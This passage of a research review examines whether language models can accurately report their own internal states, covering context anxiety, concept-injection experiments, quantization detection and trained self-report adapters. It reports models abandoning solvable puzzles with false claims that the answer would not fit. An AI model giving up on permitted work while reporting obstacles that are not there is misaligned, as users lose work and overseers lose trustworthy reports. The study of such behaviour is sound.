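Igbinedion and colleagues chose the puzzles so that a complete answer would always fit within the output limit, but by their own estimates a twelve-disk answer would not fit for the two Claude models. At about 25 tokens per move, it would take Claude about 102,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Claude would be correct to complain about length on these puzzles, but the estimate may be too high, since Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of them. The other models need about 13 tokens per move, or about 53,000 for twelve disks, which leaves DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 little room for reasoning if reasoning counts towards the limit. With ten disks or fewer, every answer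 fits easily.

### Token estimates, accuracy and length

The researchers suspected that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens an answer will take. To test this, they showed each model its own finished answer, asked how many tokens it contained, and calculated

$$T=\frac{\text{estimated tokens}}{\text{actual tokens}}$$

They also limited the influence of the most extreme 1% of values at each end. On average, *T* was about 1.24 for attempts with context anxiety and 0.81 for the rest. For a 10,000-token answer, these ratios mean estimates of 12,400 and 8,100 tokens.

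The errors are in the same direction as those Cognition saw, since a model that overestimates how much context it has used will underestimate how much is left. But the researchers asked for the estimate after the answer was complete, so it was a count of existing text rather than a forecast, and it came after any decision to give up. Giving up could even cause the overestimates. A model that gives up writes a short answer, and if it then estimates the length of the solution it was supposed to write, its estimate will be much too high. To show that overestimates lead to giving up, the researchers would have needed to ask before the model began its answer.

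They measured the cost of context anxiety with a regression:

$$Y=\alpha+\beta C+\mu_m+\gamma_d+\varepsilon$$

*Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *C* indicates context anxiety. The terms *μ*ₘ and *γ*_d account for differences between models and between numbers of disks, and *ε* is the remaining error. The estimate of *β* was −0.153, so attempts with context anxiety were about 15 percentage points less accurate than others by comparable models on puzzles of the same size. Among correct answers, those with context anxiety used 2,324 more tokens, or 54% more.

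Both results could arise even if context anxiety does no harm. A model whose reasoning has become muddled may both fail and remark on the length, and the regression can't distinguish such an attempt from one that was going well. Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunities to remark on length, so correct answers with context anxiety would be longer even if the remarks had no effect.

A second task gives a clearer example of a false alarm. The models had to find the shortest path through a square grid with obstacles, and the largest grid needed only 24 moves. The researchers estimate that even redrawing the whole grid after each move would use about 7,000 tokens. Some models still claimed that they couldn't write the answer out, and attempts with such claims were again less accurate. Correct answers with context anxiety were shorter than those without it, the opposite of the first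 task, although the paper presents the two sets of results as matching.

### Training the behaviour away

Igbinedion and colleagues then tried to remove context anxiety from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model. They collected solutions from this model and stronger ones, and kept the correct solutions that contained no complaints about length. They trained the model on the reasoning in these solutions but not on the lists of moves, so that it would learn an approach rather than particular answers. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of correct reasoning without filtering out the complaints.

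To find out whether the change carried over to new puzzles, they trained on even numbers of disks and tested on odd ones.

| Disks | Moves | Context anxiety before | After | Accuracy before | After | Accuracy of unfiltered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 31 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

The paper reports that context anxiety fell by more than half overall, and on these puzzles the average rate fell from 32% to 16%. Accuracy improved much less. With seven disks, the model went from solving one puzzle in 30 to two. It mostly stopped giving up, but instead reasoned for up to 38,000 tokens before giving wrong answers. On the smallest grids of the path task, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30.0%, but the unfiltered copy reached 23.3%, so most of that gain came from practice on correct reasoning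 in general.

The filter clearly mattered for the five-disk puzzles, where the unfiltered copy did far worse than the original model. A more important result for the reliability of self-reports is that training changed how often the model's output included complaints about its limits, even though the limits stayed the same. The researchers didn't test the trained model with a budget that was actually too small, so training might have removed only false warnings or true ones as well.

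### What the statements track

A solution for seven disks is 127 short lines, or roughly 1,650 tokens. GPT-OSS-20B complained about length on 63% of these puzzles before the training, so its complaints were poor evidence that it had run out of room. The complaints varied with the size of the puzzle, which the prompt states. Judging by the rates in the table, and assuming equal numbers of puzzles at each size, the number of disks alone would predict which attempts contained a complaint, with an AUROC of about 0.80.

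The complaints had some value as warnings, because the model failed almost all of these puzzles, although it gave the wrong reason. In the regression, accuracy on puzzles of the same size was lower with a complaint than without one, which suggests that complaints carry some information beyond the number of disks. But the judge found the complaints in written reasoning, where a reader could also see an attempt going badly. The study didn't compare the models with an observer who saw only the text, so it can't establish that the models had privileged access to anything.

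None of these reports concerns damage to the model's use of its context. The puzzles began with a short, clean prompt, and neither Cognition nor the MIT group compared the models' accuracy on the same questions in intact and degraded contexts.

The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it’s running out of tokens?* (2026) describes a small experiment, with 250 requests to Sonnet 4.5, that looked for warnings when performance dropped. When the prompt mentioned an unenforced budget of about 500 tokens, the model planned less before writing code and completed every task. When the software secretly cut replies off at 250 tokens, the model planned as usual and hit the limit 82% of the time. It could not have noticed the secret limit, because such a limit leaves no trace in the text or the hidden states until the reply stops.

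The model also did badly when asked to write code from a specification after 15 or 25 turns of conversation, usually without using any phrase such as "sorry" or "running low". This is closer to the kind of impairment that would be useful for a model to report. The evidence is weak, however, because the experiment had at most ten runs of each task per condition and a program scored the replies by matching patterns. Some of the failures were also changes of format, with the model writing its tests as prose instead of runnable code.

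## Whether models notice changes to their internal activity

Changing a model's hidden states while leaving the text alone removes most of the cues that make context anxiety hard to interpret. The altered model and an unaltered copy read the same prompt, so any systematic difference in the first tokens of their answers must come from the alteration. These experiments use artificial changes and short, intact prompts, so they don't test degraded context directly. But they do test whether a model can put an internal change into words, which a trustworthy report of degradation requires.

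### Adding a vector to the hidden states

Most of these experiments add a vector that stands for a concept. To make one, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave Claude models a prompt such as "Tell me about dust", recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is roughly what the model represents for dust in particular. While the model reads an unrelated prompt, a program then adds this vector *v* to the hidden state *h* of token *t* at one layer:

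$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v$$

The researcher chooses the strength *α*. The remaining layers continue from the altered state, and attention passes the effect on to later tokens.

If *α* is very small, nothing noticeable happens, and if it is very large, the model writes about dust whatever the question was. In between, a reply such as "I am thinking about dust" is hard to interpret, because the vector may simply have made "dust" a likely next word. Lindsey sets four criteria for what counts as introspective awareness:

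1. **Accuracy.** The model's description of its internal state is true.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends causally on that state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. **Internality.** The influence runs inside the model and not through text the model has already written.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers a fact about its own state, such as that a thought about dust is present, and does not just turn an urge to say "dust" into words.

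A report that meets the first three criteria is monitoring in the sense used here. The fourth requires more, and Lindsey tested it only indirectly, by asking models whether they noticed an injected thought. A tendency to say "dust" would not by itself make a model answer "yes" to that question.

### Lindsey's concept injections

Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the reply. The test used 50 randomly chosen words as the concepts to inject, and a second model judged the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed an injection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept.

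At the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials. These two rates give a *d′* of about 1.7, which indicates good discrimination and a strong bias toward answering no. Choosing the best layer and strength somewhat inflates the success rate, but requiring the model to name the right word makes the test harder than detection alone.

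An injected vector might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. A model might also claim to detect an injection because doing so lets it talk about the concept. When the prompt allowed Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, its success rate was still 18%.

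In some failed trials, the injected word still appeared in the reply. When "ocean" was injected, the model replied that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. When "amphitheaters" was injected at a late layer, the reply began with a denial, then used the word where it made no sense, and only then reported an injection. That report was accurate, but anyone could have made it by reading the earlier part of the reply.

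Lindsey also told the model what to look for, which a user would probably not do when the model's context is degraded. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. The model seemed aware of the injected concept in only two of the 50 replies.

### Noticing something odd without knowing what

Lindsey's measure combines noticing an injection with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately in much larger experiments on two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts and many combinations of layer and strength. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of usable replies, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. For Llama, the ranges were 4.3% to 31.7%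 and 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model claimed to detect an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had some sense of the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models notice something unusual but not what it is. They attribute correct guesses to the vector pushing the models towards the word.

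Two further experiments support this account. In one, the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, and Qwen named the concept far less often. In the other, they replaced the model's usual earlier reply, "Ok.", with the concept word, such as "Bread." At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, whereas its detection rate never rose by more than 11.4 percentage points at any layer. The out-of-place word is also a visible sign that something is wrong, but it was not enough to prompt a report by itself, since neither model reported an injection when there was none.

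Lederman and Mahowald's controls also found a bias that sham trials can't detect, because the injection itself causes it. At many layers, an injection made Qwen say yes as often when asked whether a different model had received one as when asked about itself. They therefore focused on layers and injection strengths where Qwen rarely said yes about the other model. Even at one of these settings, the altered model claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injection more often than it made either of these claims, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect. Experimenters who damage a cache should likewise ask the damaged model some questions whose answer is clearly no.

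A signal that something is wrong could still be useful when context is degraded, even if it doesn't identify the problem, because it is reason enough to check. But it isn't evidence that a model's account of what is missing is correct.

### A prompt that imitates an injection

Singh and colleagues, who had used input-only classifiers to challenge an earlier claim of introspection, accept that injection experiments involve privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. But they object that the experiments don't establish what the model detects. If every trial is either injected or untouched, "my activations were altered" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so accurate answers cannot show which of the two the model is reporting.

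The researchers separated the two with a third condition, which they call gaslighting. They opened the prompt with a string of sentences such as "You are obsessed with X" and left the activations unchanged. In the two-way version of the test, a model could report either an injection or nothing. In the three-way version, it could also report that someone had manipulated the prompt. The middle columns of the table show how often each model reported an injection in the two-way version.

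| Model | Untouched | Vector injected | Prompt manipulated | Three-way version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | rarely | clearly more often | often | Near chance, with a preference for "injection" |
| Qwen3 32B | rarely | clearly more often | often | Mostly answered that nothing had happened |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% | Did not separate the two kinds of change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% | Close to guessing on both kinds of change |
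| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% | Almost always answered that nothing had happened |

Gemma, the most extreme case, was more than four times as likely to report an injection when the prompt was strange as when one had occurred. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity is enough to explain the reports, but they don't claim the models lack introspection.

Llama 3.1 70B gave a less clear-cut result with a more conversational version of the three-way prompt. It reported an injection in 40.2% of injected trials, 17.3% of trials with a manipulated prompt and 11.7% of untouched ones. Its answers therefore distinguished injections from prompt manipulation to some extent, though it reported a manipulated prompt in 37.6% of injected trials, almost as often as it reported an injection. The rates varied a lot between concepts, and the model may have reported injections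 more often simply because they were the odder of the two changes.

### Whether noticing has to be second-order

Passing the three-way test would not be enough to meet the strong standard of Singh and colleagues, which also requires a model to represent its own representations. They call this second-order computation and compare it to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions.

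They liken a simple threshold rule for reporting alterations to the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends with the temperature. Calling the strip a representation of temperature explains nothing extra unless some other part of the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Singh and colleagues list three kinds of evidence that would strengthen the case for a model:

- The signal responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and not only to one.
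- Other processes use it, for example to make the model hedge its answers.
- It can be told apart from the cue that usually triggers it, such as an unusually large hidden state.

Other researchers require less. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* counts detecting an anomaly as a form of introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into an answer. Ferrara also speaks of second-order access, but requires only that one part of the computation use the state of another, and a learned association is enough. Ferrara excludes leakage, in which the change simply pushes the model towards certain words.

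The argument resembles the one between Hampton and Carruthers over monkeys, and better data may not settle it, since the two sides disagree about what "introspection" should mean. But even someone who only needs a reliable warning should look for the three kinds of evidence, because they help show how reliable the warning is. For example, a report triggered by unusually large hidden states would not warn of damage that leaves their size unchanged.

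### Ferrara's masked-introspection study

In a study published in August 2026, Ferrara tried to rule out more explanations at once than earlier experiments had. Each trial began with a question from an ordinary benchmark, such as a school arithmetic problem. The software ran the model once normally and once with part of its computation altered, usually the hidden states at layer 16. It then asked the model whether anything had changed and how confident it was, usually before the model had written anything.

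A model's answer had to beat three comparisons: sham trials, a text-only observer (an unaltered copy of the model) and a random change with a similar effect on the model's output. Earlier studies had matched the random vector to the meaningful one by length, but a random vector usually disrupts a model less than a meaningful one of the same length. A model could therefore seem to recognise the meaningful change when it was only responding to greater disruption. Ferrara instead adjusted the random vector until it shifted the next-token probabilities about as much as the meaningful one did.

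The study includes more than 78,000 measurements on eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The table shows how well the models' answers distinguished altered trials from sham ones.

| Set of trials | Models | Complete pairs | *d′* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several strengths of alteration at layer 16 | 2 | 11,216 | 0.004 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| All models at layer 16 | 8 | 508 | 0.000 | −0.041 to 0.043 |
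| Other layers and components | 3 | 1,113 | 0.022 | 0.000 to 0.046 |

The largest set has an AUROC of about 0.5007, and an equivalence test puts the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points. Its interval narrowly excludes zero, but Ferrara doesn't treat this as detection. Counting unreadable answers as "no evidence of a change" instead of dropping them moves *d′* to −0.122.

Such a null result can arise when a model gives nearly the same answer on every trial, because its answers then carry almost no information about which trials were altered. Qwen2.5 7B almost never reported a change, and Mistral 7B reported one in 94.9% of altered trials and 89.5% of sham trials in the eight-model set.

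Ferrara also checked that the models' activations contained something to report and that the method would pick up a report if a model made one. The classifiers described earlier recovered the alteration from the activations of both models tested. As a positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5 7B on 400 altered and 400 sham examples. The fine-tuned copy made no mistakes on 100 new directions of change and 100 sham trials, although with a sample of that size the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

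The original Qwen2.5 7B reported no change in every trial with a readable answer (94 altered and 96 sham), but its average confidence was 0.62 in the altered trials and 0.86 in the sham trials. Confidence distinguished altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647. The alteration could have lowered confidence just by making the output less decisive, so the difference may be leakage rather than monitoring. This AUROC was also the largest of eight such estimates, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it.

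Several planned controls worked only in part. Impact matching succeeded for Qwen2.5 7B, where the random change came within about 1% of the target, but for Mistral the random change was about 40% too disruptive. The other six models received a random vector of fixed length. Ferrara planned three observers of increasing strength but used only the weakest in the main results, and when the model had not yet written anything, that observer saw only the benchmark question. The experiment included no real delay between the alteration and the question, and the trials that waited for spontaneous remarks produced no usable pairs.

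Unreadable answers also left the smallest Qwen model with only 10 complete pairs and a DeepSeek model with 12. The very tight bound comes from only two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Apart from Gemma, which was also in the third set, the remaining models had at most 88 pairs each, too few to rule out a modest ability.

The results with random vectors also complicate the claim that models cannot report changes to their internal activity. GLM-4 9B reported a change in 4 of 88 sham trials and 6 of 90 trials with a targeted change, but in 38% of trials with a random vector. Ferrara interprets this as a response to disturbance in general, though the random vectors may only have made the model more likely to answer "yes". Either way, some internal changes affected the answer, even though the targeted ones had almost no effect.

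*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) found a similar gap between a model's internal state and what it reports. The study injected a state associated with pain, which changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable where its answer formed. Without training, the model reported the state more often than in matched controls only once, by 2.2 percentage points. After training, it could name the state without error.

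### A gate and a router

The September 2026 study *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* reached a more positive result with models of similar size. Its prompt contains ten labelled words. The researchers either add a concept vector to the hidden state of one word or change nothing, and the model must give the label of the altered word, or answer "none" if nothing was changed. They score only the first token of the answer. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the words.

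| Model | Right word, when one was altered | "None", when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten words would give 10%. The averages include some poor results. For example, Llama reported a non-existent change in 87% of clean trials when the labels were digits in random order.

To find out how the models did this, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model twice on the same text, with and without an injection, and copied the outputs of chosen attention heads from one run into the other. Two groups of heads stood out:

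- **Gate heads**, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports a change at all. Copying their outputs from a clean run into an injected one made "none" more common. Copying in the other direction made the model report changes to a clean run. The researchers selected 32 heads for each direction.
- **Router heads**, of which there are only one or two in a later layer, help select which word the model names.

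In the most informative experiment, the gate heads' outputs came from a run with one word altered, and the router heads' outputs came from a run with a different word altered. The models named the word altered in the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word altered in the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had their clean outputs, the models tended to answer "none" even if the router heads carried the altered word's location. Something similar may have happened in some of Ferrara's trials.

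In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) earlier found a comparable arrangement in Gemma 3 27B, where early features that respond to many kinds of disturbance switch off later features that otherwise produce the answer "no".

These experiments are strong evidence of grounding and internality, since the text never changes and the answer depends on the heads. They also count against the simplest anomaly detector, one that responds only to the size of a disturbance, because the models located injected random vectors of the same length less often than chance. However, for each model, the researchers had chosen the layer and strength that worked best and kept only the 300 concepts that it located most accurately.

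They also compared accurately located concepts with others. Both produced changes of similar size in the gate heads' keys, 8% to 22% larger for the accurately located concepts, but the heads' queries picked up those concepts' changes 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. So whether a model reports a change seems to depend partly on whether the change lies in a direction that these heads read, and damage to a context may not lie in such a direction.

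### Why the results differ

Three of these studies used Llama 3.1 8B, and its results depended on the test. Its answers to Ferrara's question were no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.482 over 56 pairs. But in the two-way test of Singh and colleagues, it reported an injection almost twice as often in injected trials as in untouched ones, and in the ten-word task it did far better than guessing. Since the model was the same, much of the disagreement must come from the experiments.

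One difference between the studies is that Ferrara mainly disturbed existing activity, for example by scaling or blanking it, while the other two added concept vectors. The layer where the change is made also matters. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 32B which of nine sentences they had altered. With a vector four times as long as a typical hidden state, the model was right 37.7% of the time when they added it at layer 6 and 89.6% when they added it at layer 0. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Ferrara tested most of the models at a single layer, so poor results at that layer do not show that the models would fail at every layer. Rubin and colleagues chose layer 0 after trying many settings, so the 89.6% figure reflects favourable conditions.

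Their work also makes Ferrara's classifier results less surprising, because it shows that a change can leave a clear trace in a model's activations long before the model has learned to use it. When OLMo's weights were still random, a classifier could already find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than chance.

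The form of the question also matters. Later training seems to give models a habit of saying no, which they can't fall back on when they have to name a sentence. According to Macar and colleagues, the untuned version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false reports nearly disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers removed a direction linked to refusals from the tuned Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The tuned model had evidently been noticing many more injections than it reported.

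It is unclear how far these results apply to the strongest current models. Ferrara warns that scale, later training and conditions of use could change the result. Lindsey found the clearest signs of introspection in the two most capable Claude models tested, but no strong link with capability among the others. Small models can report some changes in the ten-word task, so size can't be the whole explanation. The newest closed model in Lindsey's experiments is Opus 4.1, from 2025. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on its successors, because adding a vector requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell frontier models generally don't provide.

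## Whether models notice lasting damage, and whether training helps

An injected thought ends with the experiment, but a degraded context keeps affecting a model's answers until someone repairs it. The closest test so far of whether models notice lasting damage uses quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. The rounding errors affect every token the model processes. Quantization is only a stand-in for context degradation because it alters the model instead of its context. But like damage to the KV cache, it leaves the prompt unchanged, and the experimenter knows which trials it affects.

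### A comparison with anosognosia

Some people with brain damage do not recognise their own deficits, a condition called anosognosia. A patient with one side paralysed may insist that both arms work normally. Watching themselves on video can make some of these patients more aware of the problem. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, asked whether quantized models also fail to detect their own deficits, and whether showing them their own output helps.

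The researchers tested Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They made the 8- and 4-bit versions with GPTQ, AWQ and round-to-nearest, three methods of rounding the weights. Each version had to answer whether it had any internal modification, whether its weights were quantized, and how many bits they had. The researchers asked each question in 240 ways, varying the introduction, the instructions and the order of the options so that a preference for option A, say, would cancel out. The models answered without first writing out any reasoning.

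The models' reports did not track their numerical precision. The 8-bit versions answered much like the 16-bit ones. At 4 bits, Qwen3 8B reported quantization more often, but Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B hardly changed, and the answers varied a lot between quantization methods. In a second set of trials, each version first answered an ordinary benchmark question, so its own text was in context when the researchers asked about its condition. This did not consistently improve the reports.

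Izawa and colleagues also ran each version on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, which gives a measure of how much damage the models had to report. The table shows how many points the models lost when quantized.

| Model | Score at 16 bits | Average change at 8 bits | Average change at 4 bits | Worst change at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 61.6 | +0.2 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.0 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −6.5 |
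| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | −6.4 | −11.0 | −25.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1 | −0.1 | −15.7 | −43.3 |

Three of the four models lost almost no performance at 8 bits, so they had little impairment to report. The 4-bit results are more informative. Qwen3 8B lost the least, but its reports of quantization increased, while Qwen3 32B lost far more on average and its reports stayed about the same. However, nearly all of Qwen3 32B's loss came from one of the three quantization methods, round-to-nearest, and averaging the reports over all three could hide a change under that method.

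### Traces in the text and in the hidden states

To test whether quantization left detectable traces in a model's answers, Izawa and colleagues collected answers to 3,000 questions from the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of each model. They ran the answers through the 16-bit version and trained a linear classifier on its hidden states to identify which version had written each answer. The classifier was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. For Gemma, it correctly identified 47.6% of the 4-bit answers but only 29.8% of the 8-bit ones. The models' own text contained so little evidence of quantization that seeing it could not have helped them much.

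The researchers then gave all three versions identical prompts and trained the classifier on each version's hidden states at the last token. At the embedding layer, which quantization had not altered, the classifier did no better than chance. After the first quantized layer, it was right nearly 100% of the time. Its accuracy fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%. The classifier did just as well when the researchers scaled the hidden states to the same length, so the trace of quantization lay mostly in their direction.

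The classifier had an advantage over the models because it had learned from labelled examples of all three versions. A quantized model runs as only one version and has no record of its hidden states at 16 bits.

Models do much better when the disturbance affects only part of the prompt. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by disturbing one sentence and leaving the rest intact. The disturbance either set random entries in the layers' outputs to zero (dropout) or added random noise to them, and the models were asked whether the sentence had been disturbed. On undisturbed sentences, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths that still let the models answer simple questions, most answered yes at least 66% of the time after dropout and 95.9% after noise.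 The models rarely answered yes when asked whether an English sentence was in French, so the disturbance did not simply make them agree with everything.

Qwen3 32B reported these disturbances well, but its reports about quantization were uninformative. The model may need intact text nearby for comparison, or the rounding errors may be too small or too regular to stand out. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations. A partly deleted KV cache could be an intermediate case, because some of the surviving entries date from before the deletion.

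### Training models to judge text

Izawa and colleagues next trained the 16-bit version of each model to recognise the precision at which a text was generated. In one format, the model was given a single text and had to name its precision. In the others, it was given two or three answers to the same question and had to pick the one with a given precision. All the models started close to chance, and the table shows their accuracy after training.

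| Model | One text (chance 33%) | Two texts (chance 50%) | Three texts (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3% | 58.3% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 58.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.2% | 64.0% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.0% | 60.1% | 62.7% |

When given three texts, the models identified the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time but each of the other two less than half the time. A model that always recognised 4-bit text and guessed between 8 and 16 bits would score 66.7%, so recognising 4-bit text accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

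This ability has limited practical use because a model usually produces only one answer, with no answer from an intact copy to compare it with. An agent could compare its latest replies with its earlier ones from the same session, but the replies would answer different questions, so the comparison would be harder than the one in the experiment.

### Training models to read the internal trace

The internal trace looked more promising. To teach models to report it, Izawa and colleagues used an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Their method extends *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to describe behaviours they have learned. They attached the same adapter to the 16-, 8- and 4-bit GPTQ versions of a model, gave all three the same prompts, and trained the adapter to produce the correct number of bits for each version.

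Sharing the adapter rules out memorisation, an explanation that often applies to trained self-reports. Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may store facts about a model, which the model can later recall without monitoring anything. A 4-bit model trained by itself could memorise that it has 4-bit weights, but one adapter can't memorise three different answers to the same prompt. As a check, Izawa and colleagues repeated the training for two of the models with three identical 16-bit copies in place of the three versions, and accuracy never rose above chance.

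When the versions really differed in precision, the adapter was right more than 90% of the time within about 600 training steps. It eventually reached 100%, even on 20 wordings of the question that it had not seen in training. The text was identical for every version, so these reports must have depended on the models' internal states.

But the adapter had learned something very narrow. When asked whether the weights were quantized, or whether anything was abnormal, the 8- and 4-bit versions answered yes more often than before training, but so did the 16-bit version. A model could therefore report the number of bits correctly and still be unable to use it to answer a closely related question.

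The adapter also failed on other quantization methods. When tested on 8-bit models made with AWQ or round-to-nearest, it always reported 16 bits. GPTQ rounds weights in groups, and accuracy fell sharply when the group size changed from the 128 used in training to 64 or 256. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem.

If the adapter had detected coarse weights or impaired processing, it should also have responded when other methods produced them. Instead, it had learned which label went with each of a few internal patterns, which is the kind of learning researchers use transfer tests to catch in monkeys. The adapter's reports did use an internal signal, so they count as monitoring in the training conditions, but they monitored which version of the model was running rather than whether it was impaired.

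The adapter's training labels were bit counts, so it did not have to learn anything else. For most of the models, the 8-bit GPTQ version performed as well as the 16-bit one, so for those models the adapter had to separate versions that worked equally well. Training on measured losses of accuracy might produce a more general detector, so this failure does not show that one is impossible. Izawa and colleagues suggest letting models reason about the trace before they answer, or having them memorise their normal state and report departures from it.

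### Reports of steering and of single neurons

Training models to report added vectors has a similar limit. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models with vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors, up from 7.9% before training, and none of the seven models reported a vector when none had been added. Ferrara used the same kind of training for the fine-tuned positive control.

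The researchers then made vectors in ten other ways and gave them the same length. Gemma 2 9B detected between 64% and 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as its training vectors, but at most 9% of those that did not. It detected none of the vectors with a random direction, partly because one in eight of its training examples contained random noise that it had to ignore. A model trained this way would probably miss damage that scatters errors in many directions.

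The training also harmed performance on other tasks. Gemma's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the strength of the adapter by a tenth kept detection high but recovered only part of the loss. Detecting a vector also didn't help the model resist it. When the researchers added a vector that favoured a particular wrong answer, Gemma gave that answer 14.1% of the time before the training and 39.6% after it. Some of this increase occurred because strong vectors made the untrained models write nonsense, while the trained models still wrote fluently and gave the wrong answer.

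Tang and colleagues made their reports of neuron activity more faithful by adding overwritten values to the training. Their method minimises a combined error:

$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}}+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{overwritten}}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first term measures errors in reporting natural values and the second measures errors in reporting overwritten ones, with *w* setting the balance. The last term penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions. Models trained this way could report a neuron's activity at new positions in the text, and did better than models given ordinary training on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. They could not report activity in neurons or layers that were absent from the training. The adapter for quantization likewise worked in new contexts but could not report kinds of things it had not been trained to report.

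The type and amount of training may also matter. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, models learned to detect injected concepts from pairs of better and worse answers, but not from the better answers alone. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that faithful self-reports lagged far behind task performance during training and then appeared abruptly. A model that fails a test of self-report may therefore have had the wrong training or too little.

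### When a model's knowledge changes

A report about an ability has to change when the ability does. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, tested this by teaching models new facts. The feeling of knowing is a psychological term for a person's sense of whether they could come up with an answer. The researchers measured a functional version of it by asking models whether they could answer a question correctly and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

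$$J=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}$$

AUROC measures how well *J* separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The last column shows results after a further round of training on the judgements themselves.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after new facts | AUROC before | AUROC after new facts | AUROC after judgement training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
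| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

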